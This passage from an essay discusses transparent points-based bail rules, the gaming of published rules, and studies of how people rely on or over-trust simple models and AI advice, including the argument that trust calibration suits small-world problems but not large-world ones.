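A defendant can contest the bail rule in a way they could not contest a forest of a thousand decision trees. Suppose a 40-year-old has three recorded failures to appear, which gives 11 points. If the defendant proves that one of them was a clerical error, the total falls to 10, which is below the threshold of 10.5, and under the rule the judge should release them. Critics can also find flaws in the rule without any data. For example, nobody aged 51 or over can reach the threshold, so the judge should release them all, however often they have missed court. Because the threshold is visible, the public can ask who chose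 it and argue for another one.

Publishing a rule also helps people who want to game it, as banks do with capital requirements. Gaming is less of a problem for bail rules that use age and court records, because these are harder to manipulate than a balance sheet.

People who can check a rule don't necessarily rely on it to the right degree. Liang and colleagues recount a 1986 experiment in which people guessed from three grades whether a student had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple rule that was right 70 percent of the time, and warned some of them that people who tried to beat it usually did much worse. Most tried anyway and scored lower than the rule. Feedback on their answers made them depart from the rule more.

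People can also trust a clear rule too much. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Participants who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted them. Feddersen found a more favourable effect with Walmart sales forecasts, where showing users how trend, season and events contributed to each forecast reduced harmful changes. Letting users adjust each part separately led to the worst changes, and they were happiest with the version that gave no explanation.

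Researchers who study AI advice usually aim for "trust calibration", which means that people rely on a system as much as they should. In October 2026, Benk and Sokol argued that this aim suits small-world problems, where the options are fixed and someone can eventually tell whether the advice was correct. Large-world problems often have no agreed correct answer, and the advice itself may change what people want. A judge could trust the bail score to the right degree and still never consider a third option, such as sending defendants a reminder before their court date.

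Benk and Sokol argue that researchers can't solve the problem just by defining the goals and options more carefully, as decision theorists might suggest, because doing so turns it into a small world and leaves out the hard part. They would judge a decision by how well people framed it and chose a strategy, but they admit that this is difficult, because few would call a hiker's choice successful after it ended in a head injury. A careful process could also lend authority to useless advice if nobody compares the advice with results.

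A short rule helps somewhat with framing because people can see what it leaves out. Suppose courts switch to video hearings, so that missing a court date may mean only that someone's connection failed. A clerk who knows the bail rule could realise that "past failures to appear" no longer means what it did in 2015. But the clerk would have to notice this unprompted, because the points would add up as before.
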